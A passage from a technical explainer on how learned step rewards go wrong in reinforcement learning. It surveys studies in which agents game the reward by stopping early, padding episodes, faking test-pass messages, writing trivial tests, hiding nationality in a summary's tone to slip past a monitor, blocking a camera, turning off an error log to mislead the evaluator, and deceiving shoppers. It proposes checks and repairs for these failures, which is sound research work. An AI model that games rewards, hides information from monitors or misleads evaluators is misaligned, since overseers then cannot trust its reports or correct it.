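In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) find the same contrast when the agent describes each step by d known features instead of listing all states. For sum feedback, their upper and lower bounds match at d√(HK). For binary feedback, they also let the algorithm choose where to divide each episode. Adapting the divisions to what happened in the episode barely changed the bound, and equal segments gave the best bound. This counts against placing cuts at random when the evaluator only answers yes or no. If a 100-step episode is cut once at random, the longer segment averages 75 steps,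 compared with 50 for a cut in the middle.

### How many cut points, then?

The result for sum feedback doesn't mean that cut points never help with numerical scores. Du and colleagues' two bounds differ by a factor of √(SA), which is small when an episode keeps returning to a few states but large when every step is different. Their model also assumes that each step adds its own error, so a short segment gets a more accurate score than a long one. A human rater might be just as inconsistent about a short clip. A direct calculation for least squares, not a published theorem, gives the effect of using m segments instead of one in the extreme cases:

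| Type of episode | Each step adds its own error | Every score has the same error |
|---|---|---|
| The same step repeated | Same number of episodes | m times as many |
| Every step different | m times fewer | Same number of episodes |

Each episode now requires m scores, so the total number of scores does not fall in any of the four cases. If the scores are differences between prefix scores with independent errors, the noise variance also doubles. By this estimate, scoring more whole episodes is better when the evaluator's time is the main expense, but more cuts may help when the main expense is running the agent.

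But the calculation assumes enough episodes to separate all the steps, and real collections, such as Lee and colleagues' set of rated conversations, are often too small for that. The unexplained contributions of other steps then act as noise, and a cut point removes much of it. None of the theorems describes this case well, because they rely on conditions that a neural network trained on a small data set may not meet. They assume that the true step rewards are among the candidates and that the algorithm finds the best fit, and several also require value functions to remain in the chosen class after looking one step ahead.

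A developer can find out which column of the table applies by having the evaluator score some short and some long segments twice, without knowing which ones are repeats. If the variance of the difference between the two scores grows in proportion to segment length, the first column is the better guide. If the variance stays the same, extra cuts mostly add noise, and the theory clearly favours them mainly for pass-or-fail judgements.

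## How does the learned reward go wrong when an agent is trained on it?

An agent trained on the reward model can behave badly even if the evaluator is additive, consistent and sees everything, and the model reproduces every score in the data. Training searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted total, and that prediction is often too high. For example, if 100 policies would all score 6 and the model's predictions for them have independent random errors of about 1 point, the highest prediction will typically be about 8.5.

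Many of the errors in learned step rewards are more predictable than that, because they appear wherever the scores left something open.

### Stopping while the total is high

The coding agent's true contributions are 1, 5, 0 and 2. Step rewards of 3, 7, −2 and 0 also add up to 8, so a regression on whole scores cannot tell the two apart if every training episode contains all four steps. The difference matters once the agent is free to stop early:

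| Last step before the agent stops | Evaluator's score | Total of the learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 3 |
| Patch | 6 | 10 |
| Tests | 6 | 8 |
| Summary | 8 | 8 |

The evaluator prefers a finished episode, but the learned rewards pay most for stopping after the patch.

The learned totals are too high by 2, 4, 2 and 0, which is equivalent to adding a potential Φ with these values. The wrong rewards would therefore be harmless if every episode ran to the summary. But if the agent stops after the patch, the episode ends with Φ at 4, which breaks Grześ's condition that Φ must be zero at the end. Scoring the prefix that ends there would reveal the error, because the model predicts 10 and the evaluator gives 6. A whole-episode score for a run that stopped there would also reveal it.

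The sign of the learned rewards alone can decide whether an agent prolongs an episode or ends it, as with the loops that arise when advantage is mistaken for reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows this with reward models that learn to tell an agent's behaviour from an expert's. When the learned rewards were all positive, the agents failed every task and always ran into the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task with several possible endings, they led agents to end episodes without finishing the task, so episodes were shorter but fewer succeeded.

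*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that tests for this bias. In both tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or leave and end the episode. Each step adds 1 point in one version and subtracts 1 point in the other. A method with a built-in tendency to end episodes does well in the second version and badly in the first, so a developer should run both.

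*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), which fits step rewards to estimated whole-episode scores, forces all the rewards to have the same sign. In a landing task, where an episode usually ends because the aircraft has landed, the rewards are all negative, so the agent has no reason to linger. But the developer has to know in advance which sign is safe, and the constraint does not prevent every failure. Requiring the coding agent's rewards to be zero or more would rule out 3, 7, −2 and 0, but it would still allow 3, 5, 0 and 0, which give the agent no reason to write the summary.

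Developers can also remove the choice by making every episode equally long. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* did this for another reason, which was to make human feedback the agent's only source of information about the task. If an episode ends whenever a robot falls over, the ending also gives the agent such information.

### Padding the episode

Randomized return decomposition tends to flatten the step rewards. A completely flat model gives the coding agent 2 points for each of its four steps, so a second test run earns another 2 points. With nine extra test runs, the predicted total is 26, while the evaluator still gives 8.

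If all the training episodes have four steps, nothing in the data contradicts the flat rewards. Adding a single five-step episode with a repeated test run would expose the error, because the model predicts a score of 10 and the evaluator gives 8. Training data should therefore include some episodes that are longer than necessary.

Repeating a step also earns reward when the reward model doesn't check whether the agent has already done it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that language models trained on step rewards often repeat early steps of an argument that earn partial credit. Its remedy is to have the reward model look for circular reasoning and to subtract 0.3 points if the language model reasons in circles without reaching the right answer, which would earn 1 point.

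*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a language model trained to write critiques and rewarded for making the points that human critics had made. At first the reward counted only how many of the human points the model covered, so the model wrote far too many points. A second version also penalised surplus points, but late in a long training run the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then changed the instructions for comparing critiques to check for repeated arguments first.

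### Steps that always occur together

Suppose the coding agent always backs up a file just before editing it. The edit is worth 4 points and the backup nothing. The scores determine only their total value, as with the good patches and long summaries, and least squares with a small λ gives each step 2 points. An agent trained on these rewards could make the backup, skip the harder step of editing, and still collect half of the points.

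When two steps usually occur together, the few episodes that contain only one of them help the regression separate their rewards, but the estimate can still be poor. Suppose each step appears in half of 1,000 episodes and the scores have random errors of 1 point. If the steps appear independently, the typical error in the estimated difference between their rewards is about 0.09 points. It rises to 0.63 points if only ten episodes contain one step without the other, and to 2 points if only one does.

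The developer can separate the steps by making the agent skip the backup in some randomly chosen episodes. If that is not possible, a prefix score taken between the two steps shows what each contributed.

### Faking the early signs of success

A prefix predictor rewards anything that usually comes before a high score. In the training data, the message "all tests passed" might be a reliable sign of success, but an agent can print it without running any tests.

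Suppose the message raises the predicted score from 5 to 8, and ten steps later an error appears and the prediction falls to 2. The agent earns +3 and then −6, a total of −3, so faking the message doesn't pay. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the later loss counts for much less:

3 − 6 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3 − 2.1 = +0.9

Faking the message is now better than leaving the prediction at 5. If the error stays hidden for ten steps, this is true at any discount factor below about 0.93. A factor of 0.99 is safer, but faking is still better if the error stays hidden for 69 steps or more.

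If the error is never discovered and nobody scores the finished work, the agent keeps the full 3 points even without discounting. The remedy therefore requires both undiscounted rewards and a real score that corrects the last prediction. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) does both for conversational agents. Each turn earns the change in a potential, and a final correction makes the rewards add up to the verified outcome, as in RUDDER. This also removes the incentive to pad. Training algorithms that give nearby rewards more influence can still favour the fake until their own value estimates account for the later loss.

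### Language models trained on process rewards

Much of the evidence that agents exploit learned rewards comes from process reward models for mathematics. These models usually learn from labels for single steps, and they aren't trained to make their step rewards add up to the score for a whole episode. The experiments therefore don't test return decomposition directly, but they show how a language model behaves when it can collect rewards for steps that look good.

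*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model on human labels and used it to train Qwen2.5 language models. When the step rewards were added up in the usual way, training of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent, and it had learned to talk about a problem without solving it.

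The following invented numbers show how this happens. An answer has three planning steps, which earn good rewards, and three solution steps that contain errors:

| Step | Process reward | Weight when later rewards are summed | Weight under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, part 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Plan, part 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Plan, part 3 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Solution, part 1 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
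| Solution, part 2 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Solution, part 3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

With sums, training makes the opening of a wrong answer more likely and every attempt at a solution less likely. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest reward still to come, and gave no weight to the steps after the worst one. In practice they multiply each step's reward by

exp(−rₜ/T) / Σₖ exp(−rₖ/T)

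where T is a small constant, which they set to 0.1. This factor is close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others, so the rest of the training program can stay as it is.

Under the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the average score reached 49.3 per cent, slightly above the 48.3 per cent from training on checked final answers alone. On one of the tests, training with the minimum rule reached the same accuracy in about 30 per cent as many steps. But at step 270 the process reward jumped while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3 per cent. Nearly all of that gain came from a single competition test, so its size is uncertain.

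The minimum rule suits mathematics, where one wrong step can spoil a proof and the evaluator is therefore not additive. It also removes the reward for padding, since an extra step can never raise the minimum. However, it can reward stopping early. An answer whose steps earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 has a minimum of 0.3, while stopping after the first step would earn 0.9. In the late failures that Cheng and colleagues describe, models replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or gave no answer at all. The reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't reflect whether anything follows.

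*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports the same behaviour with the same minimum rule. A reward model trained on human labels gave nearly empty answers a score of about 0.65, and a language model learned to produce them after about 30 rounds of training. With the paper's own reward model, which was trained without human labels, the language model learned to write one correct opening step and stop, but only after about 100 rounds. For example, it explained that |2n − 7| = 3 has two cases, solved neither, and received a score of 0.99. Two other language models, specialised in mathematics, finished training on this reward model without any sign of exploitation.

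The researchers also used the ordinary method to train a reward model on labels from their own model. The empty answers disappeared, but the language model instead put its whole solution into a single step. This suggests that the labels, more than the training method, determine which weakness the language model finds. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems did not reliably help here, and in one case the collapse came earlier. The remedy in *Stop Summation* therefore may not work for other reward models.

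An agent can also exploit a learned reward when step scores are not summed. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on competition problems with two public process reward models. One, from Qwen, looks for the first error, and its lowest step score served as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero because the language model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

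The other reward model, from Skywork, estimates the chance of success at each step, as a prefix predictor does. Tiwari and colleagues used its last estimate as the reward, with no real score to correct it. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. These problems are very hard for such a small model, so the low accuracy alone proves little. In a more informative test, on new problems, the average reward was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it. When another language model reworded the trained model's answers without changing the mathematics, the reward fell to 0.472, so about 43 per cent of the gain came from style. Rewording ordinary solutions had hardly changed their rewards, so the rewording itself probably did not cause the drop. Confident mathematical style and correct reasoning usually occur together in training data, much like the backup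 and the edit, but training the model on this reward had separated them.

### When the reward model decides what data the agent collects

When the agent's new episodes keep going into the data, one might expect their scores to correct any mistake sooner or later, but Chen and colleagues prove that this can fail forever. Their example has two steps. Only the second involves a real choice, between actions A and B:

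| | First step | A | B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong rewards | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the agent has only chosen B, both sets of rewards fit every score. If the regression returns the wrong set, B looks better than A, so the agent chooses B again. The new score is 0.39, which also fits both sets.

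The agent in this example explores by following the most optimistic of the value functions that roughly fit the data. This doesn't help, because the regression fixes the rewards before the agent estimates what its actions might be worth. Chen and colleagues' own algorithm chooses rewards and values together. The true rewards also fit the data and allow a total of 0.40, so that algorithm would try A, which would reveal that the wrong rewards had predicted 0.38.

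The proof assumes the worst case, in which the regression always picks the wrong set when both fit. With exact scores, a single accidental choice of A would end the stall. The permanent loss is only 0.01, but an agent that simply maximises the fitted reward could lose much more in the same way if A were much better than B. Occasional random actions are an easy safeguard in short episodes. In long ones, a good alternative may require many unusual actions in a row, which random choices will almost never produce.

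Even when the agent reaches new behaviour, the old data can dominate the fit. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits the reward model during training and gives more weight to old examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved language models for summarisation and chat without new human judgements. But reweighting cannot add information about behaviour missing from the data.

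Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when developers do collect new judgements. In each of four rounds, a large reward model stood in for people and compared answers from the latest policy. The researchers then fitted a small reward model and trained the policy again. The policy exploited the small reward model less each round but still did so in the fourth, and most of the improvement came in the first three. Fitting the reward model to data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was more reliable, because policies carried over between rounds often failed to recover from early exploitation.

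### Training a new agent on an old reward

A reward model may work well for the agent trained alongside it but fail for any other. McKinney, Duan and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing learned rewards and training new agents on them from scratch. They fitted the rewards to 2,000 simulated comparisons of 50-step clips from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each.

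The settings differed in how much the original agent practised between comparisons, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million. With more practice, the original agent did better but the new agents did worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest this happens because nearly all the clips in the 8-million-step setting show a robot that already runs well. A new agent begins by flailing, and the reward model was trained on few examples of how a robot gets from flailing to running.

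A second experiment, on a 20-by-20 grid, shows the failure more directly. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into two halves, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside half. The original agents rarely left it, so the data hardly constrained the learned rewards outside, and the neural networks sometimes assigned very high rewards there. Some new agents pursued those rewards and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models, each fitted to a different sample of the data, solved the problem because chance errors outside the data partly cancelled. In all 20 runs, the new agents then did at least as well as the original ones. Averaging made almost no difference to the original agents, so testing only those would not have revealed the problem.

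On a smaller grid, extra practice for the original agent did not harm the new agents. All the feedback was simulated and consisted of comparisons rather than scores, but a reward learned by regression on scores is just as unconstrained wherever there is no data.

### Checking the reward

A good fit on held-out episodes from the old policy is weak evidence that the learned reward is right, because most of the wrong rewards above fit the old episodes perfectly. The most useful check is to have the evaluator score new episodes from the trained agent and compare these scores with the summed step rewards. For the agent that stops after the patch, the average prediction is 10 and the average score is 6. If the gap between the two typically varies by 2 points from episode to episode, 16 new scores are enough to estimate its average to within about half a point. *Stop Summation* shows that an agent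 can behave well for 200 steps and collapse soon afterwards, so the developer should repeat the check during training and consider stopping if the predicted total keeps rising while the scores stay flat.

Scoring some held-out prefixes shows where in the episode the error occurs. With rewards of 3, 7, −2 and 0, the largest error is after the patch. Errors in the middle of an episode matter most where the agent could stop, or when the rewards are discounted. This check does not suit a prefix predictor, whose predictions should instead match the average final score of new runs from the same point.

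Training several new agents from scratch on the frozen reward model takes more computation, but it tests the reward model on behaviour that the original agent no longer produces. This matters most when a developer plans to reuse the reward model with a different agent or a stronger training algorithm. The evaluator still has to score the results, because an agent that exploits the reward model would also earn a high learned reward.

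A ranking can replace numerical scores that are hard to get. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) ask a person to rank episodes, then measure how well the order of the episodes' reward totals agrees with that ranking. The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for the reverse order. Potential-based shaping, which cannot change the best policy, doesn't affect the measure as long as the episodes start in the same way.

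The person can also rank gambles, which tests the size of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose a reward function gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten and otherwise drives safely averages 4 points, and so ranks above a parked car. Anyone who would rank the parked car higher has found a mistake in the rewards, even though the three outcomes are in the right order. In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, those with access to the measure chose reward functions that trained good agents 41 per cent more often. The ranking should include episodes from the newly trained agent, since older ones may not contain the behaviour that exploits the reward.

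### Repairing the reward from new feedback

A developer who finds an error in the learned reward can correct it instead of starting again. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the faulty reward and learn a correction g(s, a, s′) that they add to it. In each round, they train an agent on the corrected reward and ask whether an episode from this agent is better than one from a reference policy, which need not be very good. The comparisons therefore concentrate on the errors the agent is currently exploiting.

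Their loss also limits what the correction g may change. It keeps g close to zero on both episodes when the original reward already ranks them correctly, and only on the better one when the ranking is wrong, so the correction mainly lowers the reward of the worse episode. This assumes that the original reward is too high in a few places, and the limits weaken over time in case that assumption is wrong. On a set of tasks designed to provoke exploitation, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. These tests used faulty rewards written by hand, so we don't yet know how well the method repairs learned ones.

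When the evaluator gives scores instead of comparisons, a natural approach is to fit the correction to the score minus the summed step rewards. Suppose the step rewards are again 3, 7, −2 and 0, and the evaluator gives 6 to an episode that stops after the patch. The correction for the first two steps must add up to −4, and the smallest change takes 2 points from each. If the developer fits only this new episode, the rewards become 1, 5, −2 and 0. Stopping after the patch now gives a total reward of 6 and finishing gives 4, so the agent still stops early.

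If the fit also includes the old complete episodes, which scored 8, the rewards for the last two steps must rise by a total of 4 points. The smallest change that fits both scores gives rewards of 1, 5, 0 and 2, which are the true contributions. The four individual rewards are right only by luck, but the totals for stopping and for finishing would be right in any case, and the agent's behavior depends on those totals.

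## Does waiting for the outcome make the score more trustworthy?

All these checks and repairs rely on the evaluator's scores for new episodes, so it matters when the evaluator gives them. An evaluator can judge a step with foresight, by what the step seems likely to lead to, or with hindsight, after seeing what it did lead to.

When an agent emails a possible client, nobody can tell how good the email was until the client replies. An evaluator with foresight has to judge the email as the agent sends it. An evaluator that waits can give the email 0 for now and score the reply, and ordinary reinforcement learning then passes the credit back to the email. The waiting evaluator doesn't have to predict what clients will do, and its scores should be harder to inflate with promises.

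### A shopping assistant judged after the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot knows the features of three products, such as televisions, and a customer who needs a particular feature has to ask about it. In training, a larger language model played the customer. It talked to two stores' chatbots, decided what to buy and said which service was better. In one version it gave this judgment straight after the conversations, and in the other it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

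The true utility of a purchase is −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Buying nothing counts as 0. A version of Llama 2 trained on immediate feedback earned nearly perfect ratings from simulated customers, but its average utility was −0.71 because it claimed that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight feedback instead raised the average utility to +0.18.

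The researchers then had 200 people shop with two versions of Llama 3:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two chatbots apart until they knew what they had bought. But the study used only ten shopping scenarios, and the information people got in hindsight was the main thing that determines utility. The study shows how much waiting helps when the late information is relevant and correct.

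Waiting for real outcomes is slow and can harm people, so the method uses simulated outcomes instead. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said and the chatbot gains nothing by distorting its answers. Utility was still 0.12 when the outcomes were simulated by the chatbot's own model, which is much smaller.

They also prove that, if rewards are discounted, the unseen future matters exponentially less the longer an evaluator waits. With a discount factor of 0.9 and step rewards between 0 and 1, it can change the difference between two outcomes by at most 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 points after 50. The proof assumes that the evaluator judges the observed outcomes correctly.

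A chatbot trained with hindsight can still deceive customers. One described a $950 dishwasher as the only one with adjustable racks, although another that had them cost $770. An evaluator who learns only that the purchase met the requirement has no reason to complain. Waiting shows how the customer's choice turned out, but not what the alternatives would have been like.

### How influence on the late score travels back

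The argument against waiting is that an agent may be able to affect what the evaluator sees later. Suppose a coding agent takes three steps. It leaves the error log on or turns it off, writes a faulty patch, and reports that the work is finished. The evaluator notices the fault and gives the episode a 4 when the log is on, but gives it a 9 when the log is off, although the patch is no better. The agent turns the log off in half of the training episodes.

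| Source of the step rewards | Gain from turning the log off, first step only | Gain including later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on whole scores | 5 | 5 |
| Prefix predictor | 5 | 5 |
| Differences between prefix scores | 0 | 5 |

The patch and the report are the same in every episode, so a regression that scores each step separately can attribute the 5 extra points only to the first step. A prefix predictor's estimate starts at 6.5 and moves to 9 or 4 as soon as the agent chooses. Both methods assign credit correctly, because turning off the log did raise the score.

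Prefix scores delay the credit for turning the log off. After the first step, the evaluator finds nothing of value and gives 0 whether the log is on or off. The extra 5 points come with the patch, when the evaluator checks an empty log (assuming the reward model can tell whether the log is on). But an agent trained to maximize the sum of later rewards still learns to turn the log off. To remove that incentive, the evaluator must not reward the first step for its effect on later scores, and the training algorithm must not pass those scores back to that step.

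### Judging each step on foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose exactly this combination, which they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, training favours the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the evaluator's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because the rewards of later steps don't count. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the evaluator in advance. In the example, turning off the log looks pointless or suspicious, so it should earn less approval than leaving it on.

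The method addresses what the researchers call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in an undesired way that requires combining at least two steps. They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, and the code earned points for the share of tests it passed. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted towards writing the tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests using an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less of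 the measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored higher because it had learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never noticed. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's score dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

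The third setting was a small grid on which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. The fully myopic agent didn't learn this trick, while agents that planned far enough ahead did. MONA also trained the behavior out of an agent that already blocked the camera every time, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

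In one variation of the loan task, the researchers replaced the rating of the summary with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision. No reward flowed back from the agent's own later step, but the agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone because this steered the frozen copy. Methods that restart from a cut point also judge a step by its outcomes in fresh runs. They can therefore reward a step for influencing the final score even when the agent counts only immediate rewards.

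This result also narrows the disagreement with RLHS, because hindsight is most trustworthy when the late evidence is a fact that the agent cannot change. In RLHS, the chatbot could influence what the simulated customer bought, but not whether the television had the required feature. The summary could influence the decision that determined its own reward.

### What foresight costs

Farquhar and colleagues describe several limitations of MONA. It does nothing about undesired behaviour that fits within a single step, such as code that checks for each expected test and prints the expected answer. They regard the shopping chatbot's flattery as such a problem, and would rather improve the evaluator's judgement of single steps than show the evaluator outcomes, which means keeping steps small enough to judge. MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the evaluator doesn't understand.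 Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a move by AlphaGo that at first looked like a blunder. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems that existed then.

David Lindner, one of the researchers, discussed these limits with Daniel Filan in episode 43 of the podcast AXRP. Filan pointed out that professional players took move 37 seriously once they saw it, so a strong enough evaluator might have approved of it. Lindner agreed that this was plausible. He often recognises good research proposals that he would not have thought of himself, and he expects agents trained on approval to surpass their evaluators for the same reason. Some theory supports this. If approval equals the expected future score when an expert takes over, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

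Lindner also said that approval is expensive to collect and that the experimental settings were unrealistic. The language-model tasks had only two steps. In the grid, the approval came from a policy that already knew how to do the task properly, although adding random errors to the approval did surprisingly little harm. Filan asked why the MONA model had not written trivial tests too, since these were correct and should have earned full marks. Lindner thought the rating model probably had a slight preference for thorough tests, despite its instructions. The result may therefore depend partly on a bias that happened to help.

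A shorter horizon also doesn't always make an agent safer, and a longer one doesn't always make it more capable. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path, one that looks two steps ahead takes the second, and one that looks three steps ahead takes the first again. Lindner said the team had not found satisfactory assumptions that would give strong guarantees.

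### Can approval and rewards be converted into each other?

Critics of myopic training argue that it makes no fundamental difference, because any approval can be rewritten as a reward for an agent that plans ahead. If M(s,a) is the approval for action a in state s, and rewards are not discounted, the equivalent reward is

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − the highest approval available in the next state s′

At the last step, the converted reward R equals the approval M. Suppose the evaluator gives 5 for leaving the log on and 4 for turning it off. The best approval available at the next step is 5 with the log on, but 8 with it off, because the evaluator then sees no errors. Subtracting these gives first-step rewards of 5 − 5 = 0 and 4 − 8 = −4. If the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, the later approvals cancel and the totals are 5 and 4, so an agent that plans ahead also leaves the log on.

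The conversion subtracts in advance the approval the agent will gain later, which requires knowing how much the agent can raise that approval. If the evaluator later gives 2 points more than expected, the total for turning off the log rises from 4 to 6, and the agent that plans ahead turns it off. The myopic agent still compares 5 with 4 and leaves the log on. Defenders add that the approvals have already solved the credit assignment problem, and the conversion only makes the agent solve it again.

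The conversion also works in the other direction. If the evaluator approves each action according to the highest total reward it can lead to, a myopic agent will learn the same tricks as an ordinary one. Myopic training is therefore not enough to make an agent safe. The approval must also exclude results the agent could get by influencing the evaluator.

One proposed compromise is to let the evaluator watch the whole episode and then approve or disapprove of each step separately. In the email example, the evaluator would again benefit from seeing the reply before judging. But if a series of steps has misled the evaluator about the final result, the evaluator will approve of all of them, manually giving each one credit for the apparent result.

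Even an evaluator who only imagines the future can make this mistake. Filan raised an objection with Lindner that the AI researcher Richard Ngo had made in 2020. Suppose an agent writes a book one paragraph at a time. The evaluator imagines how the book will continue, expects a bestseller and approves the opening, without realising that the book will sell because it is skilful propaganda. Lindner accepted that a manipulative policy could be the best one under MONA, but doubted that training would find it, because training makes small changes and each preparatory step would have to look better to the evaluator than an honest alternative.

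They agreed that the danger is greatest when an evaluator foresees the high score but not how the agent will get it. An evaluator who doesn't foresee the score won't reward the preparation, and one who also foresees the method will object. A prediction market might create this risk, because traders can bet on a high score without explaining how it will come about.

### Was the evaluator too early, or badly informed?

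In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reported that training on human-style feedback made models more convincing but no more often correct, both in answering questions about stories and in programming. The study is some of the best-known evidence that feedback training teaches models to mislead people.

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll challenged this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not see the story. The language model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could judge only whether an argument sounded good.

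The critics repeated one of the experiments with the full stories, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training instead of falling slightly. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the difference, but not all. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the models on programming. According to them, the original researchers said that the limited information was intentional, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to using this study as evidence of how strongly ordinary training brings out misleading behaviour.

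These evaluators needed to know the story, not to have more time. The same may be true of the shopping chatbots, since a customer who could have looked up the television's features during the conversation might have given equally useful feedback without waiting. When the missing facts already exist, showing them to the evaluator immediately provides much of the benefit of hindsight and leaves the agent less opportunity to interfere.

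### What a prefix score means once the evaluator knows the ending

These choices change what the difference between two prefix scores measures. Suppose the client either places an order, and the episode scores 9, or never replies, and it scores 1. Each happens half the time. The evaluator scores the prefix that ends when the agent sends the email, and the rest of the score goes to what follows:

| How the evaluator scores the prefix | Email, then order | Email, then silence |
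|---|---|---|
| By what the email has achieved so far | 0, then 9 | 0, then 1 |
| By what it will probably achieve | 5, then 4 | 5, then −4 |
| After seeing what happened | 9, then 0 | 1, then 0 |

Every row has the same totals, so an agent that adds up all later rewards has the same goal in every row. Hiding the ending from the evaluator doesn't protect this agent's training from a corrupted final score. For an agent that counts only immediate rewards, the rows set different goals. The first row gives it no reason to send the email. The second trains it on the evaluator's prediction, as MONA does. The third trains it on the outcome, including luck and any influence the agent had on the final score.

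Random cut points can easily mix these rows. If the evaluator sees a longer prefix before a shorter one from the same episode, the score for the shorter one may reflect what happened later. The regression then receives 5 for some emails and 9 or 1 for others, depending on which prefix the evaluator saw first. Showing the shorter prefix first, and recording its score before revealing more, avoids this.

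A developer could also have the evaluator score the same prefix again after seeing the ending, and store that second score separately. The steps whose scores rise most are worth checking. Some will be good ideas that the evaluator failed to recognise at first, and others, like turning off the error log, will have raised the score by influencing what the evaluator saw later.
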